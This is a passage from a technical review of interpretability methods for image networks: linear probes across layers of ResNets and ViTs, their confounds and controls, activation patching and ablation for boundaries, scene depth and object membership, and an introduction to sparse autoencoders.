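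Because of this variation, a probe's measured accuracy depends on the layer chosen. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, propose choosing the layer for each concept automatically, based on how informative and regular its representations are with respect to that concept. The same researchers studied the data that probes need in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), using five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers, including a ViT and several ResNets. Probes trained on 250 images reached, on average, 97.3% of their best measured accuracy.

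Wrong labels lowered accuracy more than small datasets did. In a standard collection of bird photographs, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that 18.2% of the labels for the chosen attributes were wrong, nearly always because they marked an absent attribute as present. Training on these labels lowered accuracy by 13.1% in relative terms, while flipping 20% of labels at random lowered it by 9.3% on average across the networks. A badly labelled concept will look inaccessible at every layer, so comparing two concepts at one layer is risky. Comparing layers for one concept is safer because the same errors affect every layer.

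De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues probed only the last stage of the ResNets, since earlier stages did not yet seem to capture concepts such as a bird's yellow belly. This is consistent with early layers having many colour units, because the probe has to distinguish yellow on the belly from yellow on a leaf behind the bird, which requires something in the layer that responds to bellies.

The layer where a probe does best may also not be the layer that computes the concept. In a ViT's residual stream, a concept computed in block 5 can still be readable after block 10 if nothing overwrites it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, therefore looks for the layer where the average probe score for examples of the concept rises most steeply. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), also on language models, follows the probe's direction from layer to layer and picks a layer based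 on where the direction settles. Both methods would probably work for ViTs, which have the same kind of residual stream.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined and labelled, a limit that applies at every layer.

### What else can produce a high score

A probe trained to detect horses may have learned to detect the fences and fields that often appear with them. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how well probes can perform by relying on such context, using the first block of ResNet-50's last stage and 148 object categories from the Broden dataset.

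1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of them with horses.

Averaged over all 148 objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time. The second probes, which were trained without any examples of their object, were right 74% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The two probes' weight vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

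That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The false alarms were images that the ordinary probe misclassified as horses, and some may have shown cows or large dogs. A probe trained on those could learn to detect legs and fur, which horses also have, rather than incidental features of the background. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without learning to distinguish horses from things that resemble them.

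The problem could also distort curves of accuracy over depth. Konz and colleagues found that the training images that mattered most to their snake probe showed snake-like textures for an early layer and whole snakes for deeper ones. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the probe detecting whole snakes rather than their texture.

One remedy is to build images that differ only in the concept. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to render images such as the same street with and without a pedestrian. They probed six small models that combine a vision backbone with a language model. The presence of an object was linearly accessible from the middle layers of the backbone onwards. No layer had a separate direction for whether an object faced left or right, although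 in some cases the arrangement of the patches still reflected it. Accuracy dropped quickly as the object moved further away. Matched images prevent a probe from relying on background cues such as fences and fields, but a probe for pedestrians could still succeed by detecting that something stands in that spot, whatever it is.

The number of activations matters too. If there are at most d + 1 images and their d-dimensional activation vectors are in general position (no accidental alignments), a linear classifier can fit any labels, even random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 100 training images per concept to probe a block that has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 activations for a 224 × 224 pixel image. As expected, all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable on the training images. Training accuracy is therefore uninformative here, and probes have to be evaluated on held-out images.

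Layers of a convolutional network also differ in how many activations they have, and averaging over the grid reverses the difference. Stage 1 of ResNet-50 has 802,816 activations, eight times as many as stage 4. After averaging, stage 1 has 256 and stage 4 has 2,048, so a probe on stage 4 gets eight times as many inputs. In Alain and Bengio's results, width can't explain the improvement within stage 3, where the error falls from 77% to 51% while the width stays at 1,024. The ten points gained on entering stage 4 are harder to interpret because the width doubles at the same step. A ViT doesn't have this problem because its token width is the same in every layer.

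Averaging can also hide small objects. If a channel responds to a bird at only one of 49 positions, its average is 1/49 of that response. Averaging also discards position, as it does in CLIP-Dissect, so a probe can recover "left of the tree" only if some channel already responds to that arrangement.

The choice of trained linear classifier seems to make little difference to a probe's results. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared three linear probes on a network for recognising individual animals. Logistic regression and the support vector machine gave nearly identical results at every layer. A simpler probe, which used the direction from the average representation of images without the concept to the average of those with it, did substantially worse. For the animal's sex, it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one at most 77% of the time. The study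 tested its probes for sex on jaguars and polar bears that were absent from the training images, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising individuals whose sex was given in training.

Accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. If one image in 100 shows a violin, a probe that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate. Researchers usually avoid this by testing on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, but the resulting figures can also overstate how well a probe would work on ordinary images. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of violin images and 90% of the rest. Among 1,000 ordinary images, it would flag 9 of the 10 with a violin and 99 of the 990 without, so only one flagged image in twelve would contain a violin.

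Choosing the best layer by test accuracy also favours layers that scored well by chance. With 100 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four points. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the top layer would score about 6.5 points (1.6 standard errors) above the average by chance alone. Researchers test all layers on the same images, which makes the errors similar and the effect smaller. Even so, a narrow peak in accuracy on a small test set is weak evidence that the layer at the peak is best.

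### Untrained networks and control tasks

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network, so a rise alone does not prove that the network learned anything. Alain and Bengio also placed probes in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. The "same colour" toy example suggests that this happens because a layer with many random weights produces many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, some of them useful by chance. The natural control is to probe the same architecture with random weights and count only the trained network's improvement over that baseline.

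Another baseline is a linear classifier trained directly on raw pixels. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that such classifiers reached 84% accuracy for concepts on traffic signs, but only 59% for attributes such as "furry" or "striped" in ImageNet photographs. A probe accuracy of 85% would therefore barely beat the baseline for the traffic-sign concepts but far exceed it for the ImageNet attributes.

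Another worry is that a powerful probe itself does the work that later layers would have done. With an unlimited probe, no later layer could beat the first. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their subject was language models, and their main task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. In the control task, each distinct word receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

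selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity suggests that the layer already represented the concept, while a probe with low selectivity might have succeeded with almost any sufficiently rich input. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech labelling, a good argument for keeping probes linear.

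The measure assumes that the layer contains nothing that would help with the control task, which is often false. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was about 94% accurate on parts of speech and 74% accurate on the random labels. Its selectivity of 20 points would make it the least selective probe in the study, but a different test in the same paper had shown the opposite. A layer that encodes word identity makes any fixed labelling of words easier to learn, which lowers the probe's selectivity even though the information came from the layer.

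The same difficulty would arise for images. Suppose a researcher tests "animal" on ImageNet and, as a control, randomly splits the 1,000 classes into two equal groups. The better a layer separates the classes, the easier the random grouping is to predict, so selectivity could fall at exactly the layers where objects are most distinct. Random-weight networks are a safer control for comparing depths because they keep the real labels.

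### Whether the last layer is best

It is common to take features from the last layer, which makes sense if everything useful improves with depth, as ImageNet classification did in ResNet-50. In larger and newer backbones, only some tasks improve all the way to the last layer. Siméoni and colleagues found that in the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model, which has 40 blocks, performance on classification and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) improves smoothly to the end. Performance on estimating scene depth, tracking objects through a video, and matching points on an object between different views peaks near layer 32, at a relative depth of 0.8. These three tasks depend on geometry, whereas classification and segmentation depend mainly on recognizing what things are.

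The best layers vary even more in *Perception Encoder*, subtitled "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network". Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained this family of ViTs, with up to 2 billion parameters, to match images and videos with their captions, as CLIP does. The features best suited to reading text, answering questions about images, detecting objects, tracking and estimating scene depth were at different layers, and the best layer differed even among the spatial tasks. On language tasks, intermediate layers of the largest model rivalled AIMv2, a model trained to write captions. On spatial tasks, they rivalled the largest DINOv2 model.

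Bolya and colleagues then trained the network further to make these features appear at its output. For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the network's own frozen intermediate features and a separate segmentation model's correspondences between image regions. The tuned version set a record for object detection on COCO, a standard benchmark. Since much of the training signal came from inside the network, the original last layers must have made useful spatial information harder to extract.

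This evidence is broader than probe accuracy but less precise, because an object detector adds a sizeable trained network on top of the features and question answering requires a language model. The best layer for such a task is the one that works best with a particular decoder, and a linear probe might do best on a different layer.

Linear probes on satellite images give a cleaner comparison between the two architectures. In *How to Embed Matters*, Gilch, Wittmann and colleagues (2026) froze ResNet-50 and small ViT backbones pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, then used linear regression to predict eight properties of an area. These were shares of land cover, such as forest or crops, and continuous physical quantities, such as the mass of vegetation (biomass), cloud cover and surface temperature. They scored each layer by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no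 better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

Most of the ViTs came close to their best average score by layers 3 to 5 of 12 and changed little afterwards. Land cover predictions still improved slightly in deeper layers, while for some models the physical quantities became a little harder to predict near the end. In ResNet-50, the average score peaked at an intermediate stage and dropped at the last one. Land cover predictions again improved with depth, and most of the drop came from the physical quantities. The ResNets were competitive with the ViTs at intermediate stages, but at the last layer the strongest ResNet reached an R² of only 0.05 for biomass and −0.20 for clouds, compared with 0.50 and 0.69 for the best ViTs.

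Because the last stage is also the widest, Gilch and colleagues averaged groups of its channels until it was as narrow as the earlier stages, and the drop remained. This control is fairly weak, since neighbouring channels have nothing in common and averaging them destroys information. Missing information also cannot by itself explain the R² of −0.20, because a probe that ignored the features and always predicted the average would score about 0. The probe must also have overfitted or stopped short of a good solution. All layers shared the same learning rate and number of training passes, so part of the drop at the last stage may come from how well these settings suited each layer.

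Average pooling over the image gave the most reliable results in both architectures. The CLS token was about as good in ViTs, and taking the maximum or minimum value was generally worse. This is expected for targets such as average biomass or the share of forest, which summarize the whole area. The ranking could be different for a single small object.

A task may also benefit from combining several layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that fits a linear probe to each layer, picks the best layer, and then looks for others that explain what it misses. The probes use ridge regression, which minimises ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², where X holds the activations, Y the labels and W the probe's weights, and the second term keeps the weights small. The method also prefers layers whose activations vary about equally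 in all directions. Across images, text and other kinds of data, the chosen combinations did better than standard alternatives such as the last layer alone. This shows that layers complement one another, which is a weaker claim than saying that an earlier layer beats the last one.

### Why accuracy can fall near the end

Batra and colleagues name two possible causes of a late decline: the last layers specialise in the training task, or their representations collapse.

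Specialisation means that the last layers prepare the output that the training objective requires and represent everything else less well. The image GPT is a likely example, because its class accuracy peaked around the middle layers. Networks trained to colour in grey images, which Batra and colleagues mention, also gave better class features in their middle layers. The satellite backbones partly fit this account. Those trained with DINO did best on land cover, while masked autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce pixel values, did better on clouds and biomass.

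The training objective cannot fully explain that result, because ResNets and ViTs trained with similar methods behaved differently in their final layers. A likely reason is that information from early layers stays in a ViT's residual stream unless a later block cancels it, whereas in ResNet-50 it reaches the last stage only if the learned weights between stages preserve it. Gilch and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

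Neural collapse, in the strict sense, occurs in classifiers trained with labels when training continues long after the network gets nearly every training image right. At the last layer, the representations of training images in each class move towards their class mean. The means of the C classes spread out until they are equally far from the overall mean and from each other. If one subtracts the overall mean from the class means m₁, …, m_C and scales them to length 1, the inner product of any two different means is −1/(C − 1).

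This has an odd consequence for probes. Divide the classes into two equal groups in any way, and let y_c be +1 for classes in one group and −1 for the others. Take the probe w = Σ_c y_c m_c. For any class d, the labels of the other classes add up to −y_d, so

w · m_d = y_d − (1/(C − 1)) · (−y_d) = y_d · C/(C − 1)

In a fully collapsed layer, all images of a training class would share one vector. If half the classes were animals, a linear probe could separate animals from non-animals without error. It could separate any arbitrary half of the classes equally well, so its selectivity on that control task would be zero. No probe could tell which way a dog is facing if its breed were a training class. Neural collapse therefore predicts that the last layer is excellent for distinguishing the training classes but useless for anything that varies within them.

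Real networks fall well short of strict neural collapse. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, the last probe misclassified 31% of new images, which could not happen if those images lay on their class means. Strict collapse also cannot explain the results for DINOv3, *Perception Encoder* or the satellite backbones, because none of them was trained on class labels.

In the looser sense, representation collapse means that activations occupy only a few directions, whatever the training objective. Batra and colleagues measured this in a CLIP model on photographs of cars. The effective number of directions was highest in the middle layers, which their selection method also favored. But the method is designed to favor evenly spread activations, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Features that occupy few directions can also still be good, since a fully collapsed classifier for ten classes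 separates them perfectly using only nine directions.

If the last layers lost information about all concepts, those concepts should become harder to decode at about the same depth within a network. If the last layers instead specialised for the training objective, the best layer should depend on the concept, with the concepts closest to that objective peaking at the end. Three comparisons within the same network favour specialisation. Performance peaked at different depths for snakes and border patterns in the ResNets, for land cover and biomass in the satellite backbones, and for segmentation and tracking in DINOv3.

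## Probes and interventions for boundaries, scene depth and object membership

Some concepts describe particular parts of an image, such as whether a patch contains a boundary, how far a surface is from the camera, or whether two patches belong to the same object. Averaging a layer's activations over the patch grid destroys most of this information, so researchers fit probes to single patch tokens or to pairs of them. Some researchers also change the activations to test whether the network uses the information a probe can recover.

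### Boundaries and scene depth in a labelled ViT

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a frozen ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k class labels. The boundary labels came from BSDS500, a set of photographs on which several people had traced outlines. A patch counted as a boundary if any of its 256 pixels lay on a contour that most annotators agreed on. For scene depth, a linear probe estimated each patch's average distance, in units of 10 metres, in indoor photographs from the NYU Depth V2 dataset.

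The boundary score is the average precision when all patches are ranked by the probe's output. It is 1 if every boundary patch ranks above every other patch. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images. Layer 0 refers to the patch tokens before the first block, and a dash marks a value that Sanghavi does not list.

| Layer | Boundary precision, trained | Boundary precision, random weights | Scene-depth error, trained | Scene-depth error, random weights |
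|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.1076 | – |
| 4 | – | – | 0.0887 | 0.1112 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

In the random-weight control, untrained blocks alone raise boundary precision from 0.392 to about 0.60, and by layer 12 the trained network is barely better than that. For scene depth, the trained network's best error, 0.0875 (87.5 centimetres), is 22% below the random network's error at layer 8, and the trained network still has a 9% advantage at layer 12. Sanghavi's description of both signals as collapsing at the end therefore fits boundaries much better than scene depth.

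Sanghavi's main conclusion is that probes recover boundaries best at layers 5 and 6 and scene depth best at layer 8, because scene depth requires information from the whole image. The table does not support a later peak for scene depth, since the depth error is 0.0875 at both layer 5 and layer 8, a difference of less than a millimetre. Small nonlinear probes reverse the order, with boundaries best at layers 6 to 7 and scene depth at layer 6.

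The two properties differ less in when they become accessible. By layer 3, 96% of the total rise in boundary precision has occurred, but only 20% of the total improvement in scene-depth error. One block later, the figure for scene depth is 95%. This evidence, from one network, supports a lag of about one block, followed by a plateau for both.

There may also be no single layer for scene depth. *DepthCues* (2024) reports separate probes for the cues people use to judge distance. In DINOv2, the best layer was 6 for texture gradients, 9 for occlusion and for light and shadow, and 12 for elevation, perspective and size. The search covered only four layers per model, so these positions are coarse, but they vary too much to summarize with one number. In the largest DINOv3 model, as already described, scene-depth estimation was best at a relative depth of 0.8.

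*OVS-DINO* (2026) also provides some evidence that boundary information is lost in late layers. It reports that object contours are visible in DINO's features from the first layers, but that fine spatial detail fades with depth.

A coarser property, whether a patch lies on the main object or the background, is also easiest to recover from middle layers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) fitted linear probes to 25 ViTs and tested them on photographs whose regions were filled with random textures or colours. Most probes stayed accurate, so they weren't relying on familiar textures or colours alone. On artificial shapes, they were more likely to classify a region as the object if it was convex or surrounded by another region. Neither random weights nor the tendency of objects to be near the centre of a photograph could explain the results. Probes on models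 trained to recognise objects tended to lose more accuracy when the textures changed, though those on one such model, DeiT III, stayed accurate.

### Removing the direction a probe depends on

Sanghavi next tried to show that the scene-depth signal matters. Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Direction ablation removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

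*From Edges to Depth* concludes that scene depth is concentrated in a single direction. Removing this direction, while leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged, raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. At layer 5, for example, the error rose from 0.0875 to 0.2291. Removing random directions had little effect. Sanghavi reports that it changed the error by under 1%, although the published values imply 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6.

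But the damage to the probe follows from the algebra. The probe's output is k(h·w) + b, where k is the original length of the weight vector. After ablation,

h′·w = h·w − (h·w)(w·w) = 0

so the probe outputs b for every patch of every image. The experiment therefore measures the error of guessing one fixed distance everywhere, which depends on how close b happens to be to the typical scene depth. Sanghavi interprets the smaller increase at layer 6 as a sign that several directions share the signal there, but a better-placed b would produce the same result.

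Two further checks add little evidence. In the first, Sanghavi removed only a fraction α of the component and the error rose smoothly, which *From Edges to Depth* presents as an answer to the charge of circularity. But the output is then (1 − α)k(h·w) + b, which changes smoothly with α for any probe. The second check removed random directions instead. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.036, so removing one would normally leave the probe's output nearly unchanged.

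Sanghavi concedes that the result shows the probe relies on the direction, not that the network uses scene depth to classify images. Fitting a new probe after the ablation would have been more informative, because if it still recovered scene depth, other directions must also have carried it.

### Patching one direction

Activation patching copies an activation from the network's run on one image into its run on another, then lets the remaining layers continue as usual. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different scene depths and copied only the component along w:

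h′_A = h_A − (h_A·w)w + (h_B·w)w

The measured effect was how far the predictions of the scene-depth probes at later layers moved from image A's value towards image B's. An effect of 1 means that they moved all the way, as they must at the patched layer itself.

| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.057 |
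| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | 0.483 |

Running the later blocks on the changed activations adds information to the ablation, because the algebra alone no longer determines the result. A change along the probe's direction at layer 8 mostly persists into layer 9, while a change at layer 1 mostly disappears.

Sanghavi infers from the decay that the network partly recomputes scene depth at every layer. This is possible, but the decay could also occur without recomputation, because the residual stream carries the change forward even if every later block ignores it, and each layer's probe has its own direction. For example, if the scene-depth directions at layers 8 and 10 have a cosine of 0.4 and the probes are otherwise on the same scale, a change along the layer 8 direction that later blocks ignore would have 0.4 times its layer 8 effect at layer 10. Separating the two explanations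 would require comparing the probes' directions across layers. The outcome is again a probe's output, so the experiment does not show whether scene depth affects the predicted class.

Patching a single direction can mislead even when the effect is measured on the network's own output, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose the activation along direction d varies with scene depth but later layers don't use it, while the activation along direction c affects the output but stays constant across ordinary images. The activation along w = (d + c)/√2 still varies with scene depth because w includes d. If two images differ by Δ along d, patching along w adds Δ/2 along d and Δ/2 along c. The output then changes because of c, even though the two original runs did not differ along c.

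### Measuring the effect on the network's answer

In the most direct comparison of probes with patching, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes and used pairs of images that differed in the number of shapes. In one test, they copied the token of a shape present in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the shape itself was the same. The token must have contained information about the rest of the image, yet probes recovered the count from such tokens only poorly.

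The results reversed in the last layers, where probes recovered the count from the tokens of shapes with over 90% accuracy but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the end. Some of this follows from the architecture, since a ViT that classifies from its CLS token cannot use the patch tokens after the last attention step. Still, the layer where a probe did best was a poor guide to where the network depended on the information.

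Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, found a similar gap for same-different relations. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT to judge whether two pairs of coloured shapes showed the same relation, either "same" or "different". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe recovered each pair's relation almost perfectly. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a "same" pair at layer 5 reliably made the network treat the pair as different, but adding it at deeper layers did not. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation had almost no effect.

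Attention in this network followed a matching order, peaking within single objects at layer 3 and between the two objects of a pair at layer 5. A DINO model fine-tuned on the same task did not develop this order, so a ViT can learn it but the architecture does not guarantee it. Both this network and the counting network had been trained on the property being studied, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a frozen backbone.

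Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, worked with ordinary classification, where the network isn't trained to report the property under study. Their images contained a cue that could sway the classifier, such as water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from a copy of the image without the cue. If z is the original class score, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

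W = (z − z_patched) / (z − z_without cue)

In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. It stopped working at a median relative depth of 0.61 in ResNet-50 and 0.57 in ViT-B/16 on bird images, and at 0.66 and 0.62 on car images. In 80% to 89% of cases, the cue's trace had begun to spread to other locations before that point. These depths differ less between the two architectures than their receptive fields would suggest, though they varied considerably from image to image. For boundaries and scene depth, this implies that a late patch token can still encode its own part of the image after the classifier has stopped depending on that location.

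### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Object membership is a relation between patches, so a probe for it needs two tokens, x and y. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) compared several probes on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with every object outlined. In the formulas, σ turns any number into a probability.

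| Probe | Probability of "same object" | Information it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(w·x + w·y + b) | One score per patch, added together |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ + b) | Products of matching coordinates |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b), with W symmetric | Products of any two coordinates |
| Pointwise | p·q, where p = softmax(Vx + b) and q = softmax(Vy + b) | A guess at each patch's class or object, then a comparison |

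The linear probe cannot represent the relation, for the same reason that no linear readout worked in the "same colour" example. If it classifies two mug patches as one object and two plate patches as one object, it must also classify at least one pair of a mug patch and a plate patch as one object. Multiplication avoids this problem. If some coordinate is +1 on the mug and −1 on the plate, the product of the two patches' values is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mixed one. Attention scores are products of this kind, so the next block of a ViT can compute the relation.

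In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It did better than the pointwise probe for classes, which suggests that the tokens distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object. It also did better than the diagonal probe, which suggests that the information is spread over many coordinates. However, the full probe has about 525,000 independent weights and the diagonal probe has 1,024, so part of that lead may be due to size.

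Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, and a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. These are the best results for each backbone with the quadratic probe:

| Backbone | Relative depth of best layer | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
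| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

Only in DINOv2 does the signal clearly build up in the middle layers and peak late. Accuracy in the supervised ViT and CLIP hardly changes from layer to layer, so their best layers could easily have been others, and MAE stays near the baseline throughout. Most of the depth column is therefore not evidence of an effect of training objective. The 72.6% baseline also makes the probes look stronger than a better baseline would. A single learned threshold on the distance between patch embeddings scored 77.2%, which is higher than MAE's best and reduces DINOv2-Large's lead from 17.6 points to 13.

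MAE's low ranking depends on the test. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, also predicted whether two points in a scene lie on the same object, but chose the pairs so that "same" and "different" points were equally far apart. With a small nonlinear readout on the last layer, MAE reached 80.7%, compared with 70.6% and 72.2% for two supervised ViTs and 91.9% for DINOv3. The two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, because these supervised models differ from the one Li and colleagues tested, and reading only the last layer may put them at a disadvantage. Still, the newer results make it hard to say that MAE lacks information about object membership.

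Adeli and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with ConvNeXt. Two supervised versions scored 60.0% and 67.4%, but one trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer scored 86.7%. A convolutional network can therefore represent object membership well, and its training mattered more than its architecture. In the 12-block DINOv3 ViT, similarity between patches followed object outlines more closely in deeper layers.

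However, late layers may lose the distinction between similar objects. Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe separated even the identical cars, but in late layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. A ViT can distinguish patches with identical pixels only by their positions, and patch position also became harder to recover near layer 21 of 24. The result comes from a single artificial image, but it fits the idea that late layers group objects by class.

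### Scrambling the object signal

To test whether the signal matters for segmentation, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to define an object component of each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled this component among the patches of an image. They then retrained the linear readouts and scored segmentation by mean intersection over union.

| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
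|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation by class | 44.14% | 41.03% | 39.20% |
| Segmentation by individual object | 35.14% | 31.39% | 28.19% |
| Training loss (DINO part) | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

Shuffling hurt the separation of individual objects most. The opposite experiment replaced each patch's object component with the average over its true object, which raised the individual-object score to 37.02%. The class score fell slightly, to 43.59%, although a half-strength version had raised it to 44.91%.

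This is better evidence than Sanghavi's ablation because the outcome is measured independently of the probe that defined the direction. The rise in training loss is the most interesting result, since that loss is computed using the network's own later layers and original objective. The experiment lacks a comparison with shuffling an equally large component unrelated to objects. Moving part of every token to the wrong place probably damages much more than object membership, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the signal and downstream performance.

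In two middle-layer examples, the probe's scores at one layer had correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 with the attention weights at the next, so the scores account for at most 4% of the variation in attention. This is weak evidence that attention uses the signal, although it may well do so.

### The signal fades with distance

A probe can score well on random pairs without representing whole objects, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of a "same object" answer changes with the distance d between two patches that really do share an object. The fitted curve was

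P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where λ is the distance over which the fading part drops to 37% of its value, and c is a floor that remains however far apart the patches are. For an early layer of DINOv3 on COCO, P fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. CLIP gave similar values, 7.6 and 0.42. In MAE, the object signal was close to chance, so there was nothing to fade.

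The curves for small and large objects nearly coincided, so distance explains the fading better than size does. Accuracy on same-object pairs still fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more, because larger objects contain more distant pairs. The 90.2% that Li and colleagues measured is therefore an average over easy and hard pairs, and it doesn't mean that all the tokens of a large object carry a common label.

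Singal argues that the fading belongs to the representation, since three different types of probe showed it. But all three were trained on pairs in which nearness was a good predictor of a shared object. Training on such pairs can teach a probe to lower its estimate for distant patches, whatever else the tokens contain. Adeli and colleagues' results are a useful check because DINOv3 reached 91.9% on pairs where distance did not predict the answer. People also took longer to confirm that two points shared an object when the points were further apart, so some dependence on distance is compatible with perceiving whole objects.

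Singal takes the 43% floor as evidence that distant patches of one object remain linked, but the curve covers only pairs that share an object. If the probe also classified 43% of equally distant pairs on different objects as "same", the floor would contain no information about membership.

In Singal's study, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after matching for distance or size. Simple similarity between tokens gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Some of what looks like object membership is therefore probably a tendency to group objects of the same class.

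It is unclear how this tendency changes with depth. In DINOv2-Large, the same-class gap was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 at the end. The gap should have grown if late layers simply merged objects of the same class, as the image of the red cars suggests. In DINOv3, the gap was largest a quarter of the way through. Singal sampled only four layers per model and calls these results exploratory. The two experiments may also be measuring different kinds of confusion, since photographs rarely contain exact duplicates.

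## Sparse features at every layer of vision transformers

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activations. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the images that activate it, as they would name a unit. Unlike a linear probe, this method doesn't need labelled concepts. It also doesn't need each unit to respond to only one kind of thing.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

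In the widely used TopK version, x is a token's activation vector with d numbers, and z holds the strengths of f features, where f is usually larger than d:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder sums the directions of the kept features, weighted by their scores. The vector b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². A second loss term trains features that have stopped firing to model the remaining error, so that fewer features stay unused.

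Suppose two units must store three concepts, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) for "green", (0.6, −0.8) for "fur" and (−1, 0) for "wheel". The encoder scores each feature by the inner product of its direction with x, with zero offset and k = 1. Each row below is a patch showing one concept at strength 5.

| Patch shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Green" score | "Fur" score | "Wheel" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
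| Green | 3 | 4 | 5 | −1.4 | −3 |
| Fur | 3 | −4 | −1.4 | 5 | −3 |
| Wheel | −5 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 5 |

Unit 1 has the same value for green and furry patches, so its top images would mix the two. The feature scores separate the two concepts. TopK removes the negative scores, which come from the overlap between directions. The decoder then recovers the green patch exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

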